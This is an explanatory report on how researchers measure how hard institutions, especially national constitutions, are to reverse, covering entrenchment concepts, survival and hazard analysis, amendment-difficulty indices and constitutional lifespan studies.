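# Measuring how hard institutions are to reverse once established

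## What "hard to reverse" means and how it can be measured

An institution is a lasting set of rules, or a body that applies them. Familiar examples include constitutions, statutes, treaties, central banks and regulatory agencies. Shared technical standards, such as a railway gauge, are hard to reverse in much the same way once people have built infrastructure around them, so this report covers both. Reversal means ending an institution or undoing its main effect. A legislature can repeal or replace an institution, but an institution can also collapse, or people can stop following it.

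Some institutions disappear quickly and others outlive everyone who set them up. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, while the US Constitution dates from 1787. Many policies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reform programme of the 1930s, soon disappeared, but Americans still pay into Social Security, the public pension scheme it created. Researchers in law, political science and economics have tried to measure this difference, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to measure.

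### Durability and entrenchment

Durability is how long an institution lasts, for whatever reason. Entrenchment is how well it would withstand an attempt to undo it. An institution may last because nobody can remove it or because nobody wants to, so its lifespan alone doesn't show how entrenched it is.

The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, compare Social Security with homicide laws to show that an institution can last a long time without being entrenched. Nobody thinks of homicide laws as entrenched, because nearly everyone wants them and a majority would immediately re-enact them if they vanished. The usual view of Social Security is that a majority today might not enact anything quite like it, but that it created a powerful group of beneficiaries who defend it. Levinson and Sachs allow that this view may be wrong. Support for old-age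 pensions may never have fallen, in which case Social Security is no more entrenched than homicide laws.

Social Security is hard to reverse even though Congress could repeal it with an ordinary statute. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, as opposed to formal entrenchment, which comes from written rules about how change happens. They imagine a coalition that wants its climate regulation to outlast its time in office. It could seek a constitutional amendment, pass a statute that forbids its own repeal, or change the election rules in its favor. It could also create tradeable emissions permits, which would give permit holders a stake in the scheme. Or it could drive polluting industries offshore and out of American politics, or give authority to a sympathetic agency. A measure based only on the written rules of change would miss these last three strategies.

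Whether an arrangement counts as hard to reverse also depends on the baseline. Levinson and Sachs find two in the legal literature. Under the first, an arrangement is entrenched if changing it takes more than a present majority, a test the US Constitution easily meets. Under the second, an arrangement is entrenched if it is harder to change than it was to create. The Constitution is a doubtful case here because its framers also needed a supermajority to get it adopted, although equal representation of the states in the Senate does qualify, since it is harder to remove than it was to enact. Posner and Vermeule, in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), use a related but narrower definition, under which a statute or internal legislative rule is entrenching if it binds later legislative action in the same form. For example, a statute banning bicycles in the park is entrenching only if a later legislature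 may not repeal it by ordinary statute.

A looser idea is more useful for measurement. In *Entrenchment*, Starr (2019) describes struggles over entrenchment as efforts to bring about change that opponents will find difficult to undo. An observer using this description at least knows to watch for opponents and their attempts to undo the change. It also means that an institution can be entrenched against some opponents and not others. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, similarly defines stability so that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. For example, a company policy that the board can drop at any meeting, but that no outsider can change, is entrenched against outsiders but not against the board.

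It is debatable whether a law is entrenched if people came to like it by living with it, as Americans may have done with Social Security. Levinson and Sachs decide that it isn't. They take people's preferences as given, however those preferences came about, and count only obstacles to acting on them. This choice is defensible, but few datasets allow researchers to apply it. Without evidence of what people wanted, researchers can't distinguish a law that persists because it became popular from one that persists because its repeal is obstructed.

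### Five kinds of measure

Researchers cannot observe entrenchment directly, because it concerns what would happen if someone tried to reverse an institution. They rely on five kinds of measure, each of which captures part of it.

- Scores of written rules take the text of a procedure for amendment or repeal (which bodies must agree, and by what majorities) and turn it into a number for how demanding the procedure is.
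- Observed rates of change take a count of amendments or repeals and a span of years, and give a frequency, such as amendments per year.
- Survival times take start and end dates, and give the chance that an institution reaches a certain age or ends in the coming year.
- Counterfactual persistence takes the later history of proposals that passed and of similar proposals that failed, and gives the difference that adoption made to the chance of the rule being in force years later.
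- Switching costs take the price of new equipment, retraining and lost compatibility, and give the amount that a user or a society must pay to move to another arrangement.

One advantage of rigidity scores is that researchers can compute them before anyone tries to amend a constitution. The scores are usually based on veto players, which *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* defines as actors whose agreement is necessary for a change. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, treat amendments as a matter of supply and demand. A rigid procedure restricts the supply, but the number of amendments also depends on how many people want. They note that rigidity scores often have no significant correlation with amendment rates, or even one with the wrong sign. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* defends the scores with the more careful claim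 that a lack of rigidity is necessary but not sufficient for significant amendments. If so, a country with an easy procedure may still leave its constitution unchanged, and a low amendment rate doesn't prove that the procedure is hard.

Counterfactual persistence handles the homicide problem better than the other measures. Suppose that 80% of the rules in some group are still in force twenty years after adoption, but that where voters rejected similar rules, 50% came in anyway within the twenty years. Adoption then made a difference of 30 percentage points, and the other 50 points reflect demand that would have led to such laws regardless. A homicide law would score close to zero on this measure, even though it would score close to the maximum on durability. Comparable rejected proposals are hard to find, which is why closely decided referendums are valuable to researchers.

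Switching costs matter most where no law forbids the change, as with a technical standard that becomes more useful as more people adopt it. They are measured in money or time, so converting them into a probability of reversal requires knowing who would bear them and how much those people want the change.

### Survival, hazard and half-life

Medical statisticians developed most of the tools for studying survival times, and their definitions apply to institutions with little adjustment. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) defines the two central quantities. The survival function, $S(t)$, is the probability that an institution lasts from the starting point to time $t$. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard, $h(t)$, is the rate at which institutions that have lasted until time $t$ end at that time. With yearly data, this is the chance that an institution still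 standing ends within the next year.

Anyone who knows one of these can work out the other. Adding up the hazard from the start to time $t$ gives the cumulative hazard $H(t)$, and $H(t) = -\ln S(t)$. If the hazard is a constant $h$, the cumulative hazard is just $ht$, and so

$$S(t) = e^{-ht}$$

The half-life is the time by which half of the group has gone. Setting $S(t)$ to one half gives

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{h} \approx \frac{0.693}{h}$$

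A yearly hazard of 3.6% therefore means a half-life of 0.693/0.036, or about 19 years. A quarter of the group is left after 38 years and an eighth after 58. With a constant hazard, an institution that has stood for 60 years faces the same 3.6% risk next year as a new one.

In practice, hazards change with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a post on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect by one of the constitutional endurance book's authors, puts the hazard for constitutions at a peak of roughly 27 deaths per 1,000 at age fifteen, falling to about 20 per 1,000 by age fifty. Under the half-life formula, a hazard that never rises above 2.7% a year implies a half-life of at least 25 years, which doesn't fit the nineteen-year figure from that book. The curve may be a smoothed or adjusted estimate and the nineteen years a raw count. Either way, the curve is better evidence of how the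 risk changes with age than of how high it is.

The researcher also has to choose what counts as an ending. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* ranks political changes from easiest to hardest: new policy under the existing constitution, amendment, and replacement of the constitution. A study that counts only replacements as endings will report much longer lifespans for constitutions than one that also counts major amendments, though both may be right under their own definitions.

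Some institutions haven't ended yet, so their full lifespans are unknown. Statisticians call this censoring. Averaging only the lifespans of the institutions that did end can badly underestimate how long institutions last, because it leaves out the long-lived ones that outlast the study. For example, suppose researchers follow a group of institutions for 30 years, all founded at the same time and with a constant hazard of 3.6% a year. The true average lifespan is about 28 years, but the average among those that ended during the study is about 12.

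Clark and colleagues describe the standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each case for as long as it was observed. Suppose we follow ten agencies from their founding. A government abolishes one in year 5, so nine tenths survive. Two others are so new that their records stop at year 8. In year 12 a government abolishes one of the seven still under observation, so six sevenths of those survive. The estimated chance of lasting beyond year 12 is 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%. The two new agencies count toward the estimate until their records stop, and the method doesn't treat them as abolished after that.

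This works only if the cases that drop out face the same later risk as the cases that stay. The assumption fails in a drug trial if patients leave because the drug made them ill. It might fail for public bodies if ministers merge an agency into another just as they were about to abolish it. If the researcher records that merger as a loss of contact, the estimate will overstate how long agencies survive.

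### How a mixed group appears to harden

The hazard for a group of institutions can fall over time even if none of them becomes harder to remove as it ages. Suppose that half of 1,000 institutions are fragile, with a 10% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. Even if these risks never change, the group's hazard falls because the fragile institutions tend to end sooner, leaving a larger share of sturdy ones.

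| Year | Fragile ones left | Sturdy ones left | Hazard for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 61 | 409 | 2.2% |
| 40 | 7 | 334 | 1.2% |

The group's expected losses in the first year are 50 fragile institutions and 5 sturdy ones, or 5.5% of the total. By year 20, the expected annual losses have fallen to about 6 of the 61 remaining fragile institutions and 4 of the 409 remaining sturdy ones, or 2.2% of those left. The group's hazard has fallen by more than half because most of the fragile institutions are gone, even though no single institution has become harder to remove. The group's half-life is also misleading. It is about 17 years, while the half-life is under 7 years for the fragile institutions and about 69 for the sturdy ones.

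*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) describes several such illusions. Released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out, which could mean that each of them is gradually reforming, or that some were never going to reoffend and the rest did so early. Divorce rates rise in the first years of marriage and then fall. Vaupel and Yashin show that this hump can appear even if no marriage goes through a dangerous period, provided that risk climbs steadily for some couples and the others are immune. I-CONnect's post reports a similar hump for constitutions and compares it to divorce, but a peak at age fifteen doesn't show that any particular constitution gets safer afterwards.

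Hidden differences in risk can also distort comparisons between groups. Researchers often summarise the effect of a protective feature as a hazard ratio, the hazard with the feature divided by the hazard without it. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) describes an imaginary drug trial in which half of the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk. The drug halves everybody's hazard, from 0.5 to 0.25 for carriers and from 0.1 to 0.05 for the rest. At the start, a researcher who cannot see the gene finds a ratio of 0.5. By time 5, carriers make up 12% of the survivors without the drug but 27% of the survivors with it, because the drug has kept more of them alive, and the ratio has risen to about 0.7. The drug seems to be wearing off, although it still halves each patient's hazard. In the same way, a constitutional clause that gave constant protection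 would seem to weaken with age if researchers did not account for which countries had a history of coups.

Bartlett and colleagues deliberately chose extreme numbers, and they note that the distortion shrinks when endings are rare or the hidden differences are modest. This offers limited reassurance about constitutions, which rarely end in any one year but commonly end within fifty years.

Institutions may still harden over time. Social Security's beneficiaries did become a political force, and hardening of that kind would produce the same falling curve. Researchers can't separate the two explanations using only ages and end dates. They also need either information about which institutions were fragile to begin with or a record of what happened when people tried to remove them.

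### Counting attempts as well as successes

An institution's yearly hazard is roughly the chance that someone makes a serious attempt to reverse it that year multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. One institution could have a hazard of 3.6% from a 36% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance of success, and another could have the same hazard from a 4% chance of an attempt and a 90% chance of success. Both have a half-life of 19 years, but the first lasts because most attempts fail, while the second lasts because attempts are rare, even though they usually succeed.

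In an interview with DiMaggio in *Democracy's Long Game*, Starr argues that a pattern can look entrenched in law only because no determined opponent has yet tried to undermine it. His example is the American law on national emergencies. Congress trusted presidents when it wrote the law and did not clearly define an emergency. President Trump later used the law to fund a border wall that Congress had declined to pay for, so the earlier decades without abuse were evidence about the presidents as much as about the law.

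Failed attempts to reverse an institution are some of the best evidence that it is hard to reverse. If an institution has survived 30 independent and equally serious attempts, it is hard to believe that each had a 10% or higher chance of success, because the chance of surviving all 30 would then be at most about 4%. Thirty years without an attempt would not support the same conclusion.

Counts of attempted reversals are hard to interpret, though. The US Constitution has seen thousands of failed amendment proposals, and *Measuring Amendment Difficulty* asks whether that, together with the small number of successes, is enough to prove it the hardest in the world to amend. It concludes that no existing ranking based on written rules is reliable. Counting proposals wouldn't fix the rankings, because some legislators introduce proposals for show. A worse problem is that opponents who expect to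 lose may never try, so the institutions that are hardest to reverse can have the fewest recorded attempts. A good dataset would need to record who made each attempt, how much money or effort they were willing to put into it and how close they came to succeeding.

Looking only at survivors makes all of this worse. Somebody who wants to learn how to make a policy last needs to compare Social Security, which built up a large group of supporters, with the New Deal policies that vanished. If several of those also had organised supporters, then having supporters doesn't explain why Social Security lasted. In the table above, two thirds of the original institutions are gone by year 40. Somebody who saw only the 334 sturdy and 7 fragile ones that remain could easily conclude that institutions of this type tend to last.

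### Ending an institution and restoring what came before

The cost of reversing an institution is different from the chance that someone will reverse it, and an expensive reversal can be more likely than a cheap one. Starr tells DiMaggio that in 1860 the investment in slaves was greater than the total American investment in railroads and manufacturing, and he calls abolition one of the greatest expropriations of wealth in history. Few institutions have been more expensive to end by that measure, yet slavery was abolished within five years, through war. By contrast, repealing a subsidy might save the public money immediately and still be very unlikely, because the few people who receive it will fight for it and the many who pay for it barely notice.

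Even a successful reversal may not restore the earlier state. Levinson and Sachs observe that many Americans rely on Social Security and so do not save for retirement in other ways. Congress could abolish the programme in a single vote, but it could not give people the savings they would have built up over forty years without it. Likewise, if a climate law pushed factories abroad, repealing it would not by itself bring them back.

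Most survival data record when an institution ended, but not how much disruption followed. A law repealed after one year and a law repealed after fifty each count as one ending, although people have had far longer to arrange their lives around the older law. A high hazard rate alone is therefore weak evidence that mistakes can be corrected with little disruption.

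## Scoring how hard a constitution is to amend

Most written constitutions include rules for their own amendment. *A Comparative Note on Amendment Processes* points out that these rules vary in how many people must agree to a change and who those people are. The US Constitution, for instance, requires two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states. An amendment difficulty index scores rules like these so that researchers can rank constitutions and check whether those with higher scores are amended less often.

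### Turning a procedure into a number

Donald Lutz did much of the early work. For *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), he examined every amendment in the fifty US states since 1776 and compared the patterns with those in 32 national constitutions. The paper reports an equation that predicts amendment rates close to the actual ones. According to *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, Lorenz (2005) tried to apply Lutz's index to additional countries but failed.

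An index by La Porta and colleagues (2004), whose scoring rules the same article quotes, is easier to follow. A constitution gets one point for each of these that an amendment needs:

- a majority of the legislature
- the approval of the head of state
- a referendum
- more than 66% of the votes in the legislature
- the approval of both houses
- the approval of the legislature in two consecutive terms
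- the approval of a majority of the state legislatures

The scale runs from 1 to 4. Taken literally, the scoring rules give the United States 4 points, for the legislative majority, the two-thirds requirement, the second house and ratification by the states. Germany requires two thirds of both chambers and gets 3. Greece requires votes in two successive parliaments with an election in between, one by three fifths and the other by a simple majority. It gets 2, because three fifths is below 66%.

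The data don't determine these weights. A referendum adds one point and so does a second chamber, even if the same parties control both chambers. Other researchers use different criteria. Lijphart sorts countries into four groups by the size of the majority they require, while Anckar and Karvonen look mainly at which actors must agree. Lorenz combines the type of majority with the number of bodies that vote, and Rasch and Congleton measure the required consensus and the number of veto players.

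In their work on constitutional endurance, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton combined the written procedure, the country's actual amendment rate, and social conditions such as economic development into one score. The score may describe a country's overall flexibility quite well, but researchers can't use it to test whether rigidity reduces amendment, because it already includes the amendment rate.

### An index built from veto players

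The political scientist George Tsebelis, who wrote *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* and then the book *Changing the Rules* (2025), tries to derive his index from a theory of what amendment rules do. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* illustrates the theory with seven legislators whose preferences lie at points 1 to 7 on a line. Suppose an amendment needs five votes and the existing rule is at point 3. Only four legislators want to move it to the right and only two want to move it to the left, so it stays. The same is true of a rule at any point from 3 to 5. If an amendment needs six votes, the range of rules that can't be changed widens to 2 to 6. Tsebelis calls this range the core, and a larger core means a more rigid constitution.

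Nobody can know what legislators will want on every future question, so the index leaves preferences out and adds up the majorities required. Greece requires majorities of 3/5 and 1/2, so it scores 1.10. A second chamber raises the score only to the extent that its party composition differs from the first chamber's. Tsebelis measures this difference as a distance, which is zero if each party has the same share of seats in both chambers. For Germany the distance was 0.281 at the end of 2013, so its score before smaller adjustments is 2/3 × 1.281, or about 0.854. Smaller complications, such as a quorum or a compulsory delay, each add or subtract 0.01. Germany requires two thirds of all members, not just of those present, which adds 0.01 and brings its score to 0.864.

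Tsebelis's index ranks Greece's constitution as harder to amend than Germany's, while La Porta's ranks Germany's as harder. The difference comes from weighting, not from a mistake in either index. Tsebelis treats the second Greek parliament as a full extra veto player and Germany's second chamber as a modest one, while La Porta gives each one point.

Tsebelis's treatment of alternative procedures is harder to defend. If a constitution offers several routes to amendment, he scores the one it lists first and subtracts 0.01 for the others. An easy second route could matter far more than that because, as he acknowledges, politicians will use whichever route is easiest for them. The Italian prime minister Matteo Renzi could have sought either two-thirds majorities in both chambers or simple majorities followed by a referendum. He chose the referendum, which he lost, because his reform would have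 weakened the Senate and two thirds of the senators would not have voted for it.

### How far the indices agree

*Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a chapter of Tsebelis's book, compares his scores with seven other indices. A correlation of 1 would mean two indices rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no linear relationship.

| Index | Correlation with Tsebelis's index | Countries in common |
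|---|---|---|
| Rasch and Congleton | 0.78 | 17 |
| Lutz | 0.62 | 23 |
| Lorenz | 0.59 | 34 |
| La Porta and colleagues | 0.44 | 41 |
| Lijphart | 0.23 | 26 |
| Anckar and Karvonen | 0.16 | 52 |
| Ginsburg and Melton | 0.09 | 66 |

His index agrees best with indices that share few countries with it, and barely agrees with the two that share the most. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the earlier indices with each other, they found only three pairs with a correlation above 0.5, and one pair with a negative correlation. Garoupa and Botelho (2021) also found contradictions among the available indicators in a study of 37 countries.

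Tsebelis offers a plausible explanation for why indices rank countries differently. The people who write constitutions can protect them by requiring large majorities or the consent of many bodies, and they tend to use one instead of the other. Among countries where a single body decides, 89% require at least two thirds of the votes, compared with 52% of those with three bodies. Bulgaria and Mongolia require three quarters of a single chamber, while Denmark and Ireland require simple majorities in three bodies. An index based mainly on majorities will rank Bulgaria above Denmark, and one based on the number of bodies will do the opposite.

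The US Constitution scores as hard to amend under almost every method researchers use. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that earlier studies placed it among the hardest, along with those of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Korea and Switzerland. Germany's place on that list is less certain, because its score of 0.864 is slightly below the average of 0.88 for the 94 democracies in Tsebelis's article.

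### Ginsburg and Melton's challenge

If the indices measured difficulty well, countries with high scores should amend their constitutions less often. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, tested this on 790 current and past constitutions. They reported that the variables describing the written procedure were never statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily account for their apparent effects. Often the effects ran opposite to what was expected. For example, procedures that demanded larger majorities were associated with more amendments.

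Ginsburg and Melton proposed that formal amendment rules matter less than amendment culture, the shared attitudes in a country about whether amending the constitution is desirable, regardless of what the amendment says. The United Kingdom illustrates this. A simple majority in Parliament can change its constitution, but Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, argue that the country's constitutional culture obliges politicians to restrain themselves. Ginsburg and Melton also conclude that political barriers in the United Kingdom work so well that formal ones are unnecessary.

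Attitudes are hard to observe across hundreds of constitutions, many of them no longer in force. Ginsburg and Melton therefore measured amendment culture by the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution. This predicted the current rate better than the amendment rules did, but it gives some odd results. The previous constitution of the United States, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended, so *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* calls American amendment culture "fossilized" on this measure. The Articles lasted less than a decade, so they provide little evidence about Americans' attitudes over the following two centuries.

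Several scholars concluded that researchers should stop scoring the formal amendment rules. Tsebelis quotes Versteeg and Zackin (2016), who leave those rules out of their measure of entrenchment because political norms mediate them "so dramatically". Marshfield (2018) prefers the actual amendment rate because it presumably reflects both the formal barriers and attitudes toward amendment. The rate does reflect both, but it can also be low because people are content with their constitution, so it can't replace a measure of difficulty.

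Tarabar and Young tried to measure the culture more directly, using international survey indices of cultural traits for up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries. Amendment rates were higher in individualistic cultures and lower in cultures that are uncomfortable with uncertainty. Individualists may be more willing to amend a constitution to suit their own interests, while people who dislike uncertainty may value a predictable constitution. Once Tarabar and Young included these traits, the past amendment rate was no longer a reliable predictor. If they are right, Ginsburg and Melton's measure partly reflected broader national attitudes.

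Tsebelis finds the cultural explanations insufficient. He argues that individualism should affect taxes more directly than constitutions, yet in a sample of 28 democracies, the more individualistic ones collected more income tax, not less. This isn't a strong rebuttal, since rich countries tend to have both individualistic cultures and high taxes. But a correlation across 54 countries doesn't show how the personal values people report in surveys would affect votes on constitutional amendments.

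### Tsebelis's reply

Tsebelis mainly objects to Ginsburg and Melton's use of the past amendment rate to explain the current one. Suppose that a country requires three quarters of its legislators to approve an amendment, keeps that rule when it adopts a new constitution, and rarely amends either one. If a statistical model includes the old amendment rate, that rate will account for most of the new one and leave little for the three-quarters rule to explain. The result will look like an effect of "culture", even though the rule may have caused both low rates. Tsebelis found that most of the democracies he checked had kept equally rigid amendment rules when they replaced their constitutions, so the problem is not just theoretical. His objection doesn't prove that culture is unimportant, but it makes Ginsburg and Melton's result poor evidence that the rules are unimportant.

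*Constitutional Rigidity Matters* raises three further objections:

- Many of the 790 constitutions belonged to dictatorships, which have no need to follow their own amendment rules. Tsebelis includes only democracies, and only the years in which they were democratic.
- Ginsburg and Melton counted trivial amendments and major ones equally. Tsebelis asked country experts to sort amendments into fundamental, significant and insignificant ones, and his own team scored the countries where no expert replied.
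- A standard regression looks for a steady fall in the average amendment rate as rigidity rises, which isn't quite what the theory predicts.

The last objection follows from Tsebelis's claim that high rigidity is enough to make significant amendments rare, while low rigidity allows them but doesn't cause them. If he is right, rigid constitutions should all have low amendment rates, while the rates of flexible ones should range from very low to very high. Statisticians call this uneven spread heteroskedasticity. Because his theory predicts it, Tsebelis fits a model in which rigidity can affect both the average amendment rate and the spread around it.

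The 2025 book applies this model to 103 democracies. The table below uses the model's coefficients to compare a constitution that can be amended by a simple majority in one chamber (a score of 0.5) with one that also requires a referendum (a score of 1.0). Each rate is the share of democratic years in which the country adopts at least one amendment of the given kind.

| Amendments counted | Predicted rate at 0.5 | Predicted rate at 1.0 | Fall in the spread |
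|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 22% | 20% |
| Significant and fundamental | 18% | 10% | 40% |
| Fundamental only | 6% | 3% | 75% |

For fundamental amendments, the difference is between about one every 17 years and one every 31 years. The effect on the average is statistically significant in all three rows, but the effect on the spread is significant only for the two groups of more important amendments, not for all amendments together. This fits Tsebelis's view that politicians calculate more carefully when more is at stake.

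The narrower spread is consistent with Tsebelis's logic but does little to distinguish it from other theories. An amendment rate cannot fall below zero, so countries have less room to differ when the average is close to zero. Some narrowing would therefore appear under almost any theory in which rigid rules reduce amendments, and it would be greatest for the rarest kind of amendment.

The findings also depend somewhat on which countries count as democracies. Tsebelis repeats his tests with stricter cutoffs on a standard democracy scale. Among the 72 countries that score 8 or higher, rigidity still lowers the average rate of all amendments in a simple model, but its effect on the average for weightier amendments is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This may not mean much, since a smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect, but it fits poorly with a theory that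 predicts the clearest results for the most important amendments.

### What the scores leave out

All of these indices concern formal changes to the text, but a constitution can change without them. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed women equal rights, passed Congress in 1971 and 1972, but too few states ratified it. Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution* describes how Supreme Court decisions meanwhile made it harder to argue that the amendment would change the law. In a count of amendments, this is a failure, although its supporters got part of what they wanted from the courts.

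Politicians sometimes have good reasons to avoid a formal amendment. *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023) discusses Americans before the Civil War who wanted the federal government to use its powers more actively. Proposing an amendment would have implied that the Constitution was defective, which could have ended their careers. When they controlled the government, they expanded federal power without amendments, and historians now have trouble tracking these changes because the text stayed the same.

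Rigid amendment rules may lead to more informal change, since courts have more freedom when nobody can easily overrule them. *Interpreting an Unamendable Text* (2018) examines texts that interpreters regard as almost impossible to amend, including the US Constitution and some major statutes. Tsebelis cites a study by Santoni and Zucchini of Italy's Constitutional Court between 1956 and 1992, which found that the court disputed the constitutionality of laws more often when the parties were so far apart that an amendment was harder to pass. The study covers only one court, and Contiades and Fotiadou consider it far from clear that difficult amendment generally leads to more informal change. If it does, a high difficulty score would predict that a constitution's words will stay the same while their meaning shifts.

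People can also ignore or bend the amendment rules. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, named after the article of the US Constitution that governs amendments, argues that legally questionable amendments have been the norm in American history and that an amendment's success has not depended mainly on following the written procedure. Tsebelis leaves out dictatorships because they may disregard their constitutions, but he includes the United States.

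A single score for a whole constitution also hides the differences between its clauses. Many constitutions forbid amending certain parts, often those about human rights or the form of government. Tsebelis's index leaves out special procedures for particular articles, so Germany's score of 0.864 doesn't account for its constitution's ban on amending some principles, such as human dignity. Garoupa and Botelho include limits on content as well as the usual procedural rules, but only for their 37 countries.

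Even an unamendable clause may offer less protection than it seems to. In The Sun's *Made to Be Broken*, Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment, discusses the Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which John Locke wrote in 1669 and intended to last forever, but which did not. Ordinary protections can have gaps too. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes an Israeli provision that takes two thirds of the parliament to change directly, but that a simple majority can get around by changing a neighbouring article.

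Party alignment may be the most important omission. Ginsburg and Melton point out that two countries with the same procedure will amend at different rates if one has a dominant party that favors amendments and the other has many small parties that oppose them. Tsebelis captures a little of this by comparing the parties' shares of the two chambers. If each party had held the same share of both German chambers in 2013, Germany's score would have been about 0.68 instead of 0.864, with no change to the constitution's text. But he applies the composition at the end of 2013 to the country's whole democratic history, and he doesn't measure how much the parties disagree.

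Parties can also change what a rule does, as in Greece. The compulsory election between the two votes on an amendment accounts for 0.5 of Greece's score of 1.10, supposedly because it gives voters a say. But Contiades and Fotiadou report that amendments normally play no role in Greek elections. They see distrust between polarised parties as the main obstacle, because it makes the required majorities hard to reach.

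### What a score can predict

In Tsebelis's 94 democracies, constitutions that are one standard deviation more rigid have amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower, on average, so rigidity accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in amendment rates between countries. That is enough to reject the claim that the rules don't matter, but too little to forecast one country's amendments reliably from its score alone.

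Forecasts of how often a constitution will be amended should be more reliable for rigid constitutions than for flexible ones. If amendment requires large majorities and the approval of several bodies, significant amendments will probably be rare. If it requires only a simple majority, they could be rare or frequent, and what the main parties want is a better guide than the score. Even rigid constitutions can be amended often. Tsebelis calls the gap between a country's actual amendment rate and the rate its rules would predict "time inconsistency". In earlier work with cruder measures of rigidity, he found that countries amend long constitutions more often than their rules suggest.

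A score also measures only how hard it is to change matters that the constitution covers. Slovenia's constitution requires a two-thirds majority to change the electoral system. France leaves its electoral system to ordinary law, so it was able to switch to proportional representation in 1985 and back in 1986 without amending its constitution.

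## How long constitutions last and what ends them

A government that cannot amend its constitution may discard it and adopt another. Amendment rates and difficulty scores don't measure this, so researchers use survival data to study how long whole constitutions last. The main study is Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Two earlier drafts explain the methods in detail, and their results sometimes differ from the book's.

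### What counts as an ending

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers every independent state from 1789 to 2006 except the United Kingdom. A document counts as a constitution if it carries that name or a similar one, if its own terms make it the highest law, or if it creates or suspends a branch of government. It ends when a government formally suspends it or when a new, interim or reinstated constitution takes its place. By 2006, other constitutions had replaced 518 of the 792 that met this definition, governments had suspended 82, and 192 were still in force.

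Whether a change is an amendment or a replacement depends on procedure. If the drafters follow the existing amendment rules, the old constitution continues, however much they rewrite. The US Constitution counts as a replacement because its framers ignored the amendment rules of the Articles of Confederation. South Korea has repeatedly overhauled its constitution through formal amendment, while Afghanistan made minor changes in 1990 and called the result a new constitution. A constitution that rulers ignore still counts as in force until somebody formally suspends or replaces it.

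### Eight, nine or nineteen years

Sources give several figures for the typical lifespan of a constitution. The lowest comes from *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2006), the first draft of the study.

| Figure | Where it appears | Statistic | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2006 draft | Median lifespan, apparently not corrected for censoring | 736 constitutions, 1789–2005 |
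| 14.9 years | 2006 draft | Mean lifespan, apparently not corrected | The same 736 |
| 17 years | 2007 draft | Mean lifespan | 792 constitutions, 1789–2006 |
| 18 years | 2007 draft | Age by which half have ended, corrected for censoring | The same 792 |
| 19 years | 2009 book | Predicted lifespan | National constitutions since 1789 |
| 9 years | Publisher's page for the book | "Only half live more than" this | Not stated |

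Many constitutions in the data were young and still in force when the study ended, so their full lifespans are unknown. This censoring probably explains most of the gap between the uncorrected figure of 8 years and the median of 18. The mean of 17 years also looks uncorrected. A corrected mean should be well above the median, because about a fifth of constitutions reach the age of fifty.

The publisher's figure of nine years is probably a misprint. A University of Illinois page has the same description of the book by Elkins and colleagues, but with "nineteen" instead of nine. Nineteen also fits the 2007 draft's corrected median. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, call nineteen years the "average predicted age at death", although the average and the median should differ when lifespans are this skewed. The safest reading is that about half of constitutions end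 within nineteen years.

Even this figure describes the typical constitution rather than the typical country. If one country keeps a constitution for 100 years while another adopts twenty that last 5 years each, the average lifespan is under 10 years, even though the 100-year constitution covers half of the two countries' combined history. The real data have a milder version of this problem. The Dominican Republic's 29 constitutions and Haiti's 24 make up about 7% of the world's total.

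In the 2007 draft, the mean lifespan of a constitution was 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. Constitutions adopted after 1945 were about 1.7 times as likely to end in a given year as those adopted before 1919, after accounting for other measured differences.

### Risk by age

The three versions of the study give different ages at which constitutions are most at risk. The 2006 draft finds that the risk peaks in a constitution's early forties, with a second, very uncertain peak at about 140 years. The 2007 draft finds peaks at around ten and thirty-five years. The book finds the single peak at fifteen years that I-CONnect compared to divorce. Because the peaks move so much between versions, they are weak evidence that any particular age is dangerous.

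There is better evidence that older constitutions face a lower risk of ending. If the risk were the same at every age and half of constitutions ended by age 18, about 15% would be left at age 50. The 2007 draft gives a higher share, 19% in one passage and 25% in another. The risk probably falls with age partly because fragile constitutions end early. Old constitutions can still end, as when Sweden replaced its 165-year-old constitution in 1974.

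The hazard in I-CONnect's post peaks at 2.7% a year, which is hard to reconcile with a nineteen-year lifespan. The 2007 data contain 571 endings in 12,454 country-years, or about 4.6% a year, so the post's curve probably does not show the raw yearly risk.

### What raises and lowers the risk

To estimate what affects survival, Elkins and colleagues use a Weibull model, in which the hazard at age $t$ is

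$$h(t) = \lambda p t^{p-1} e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

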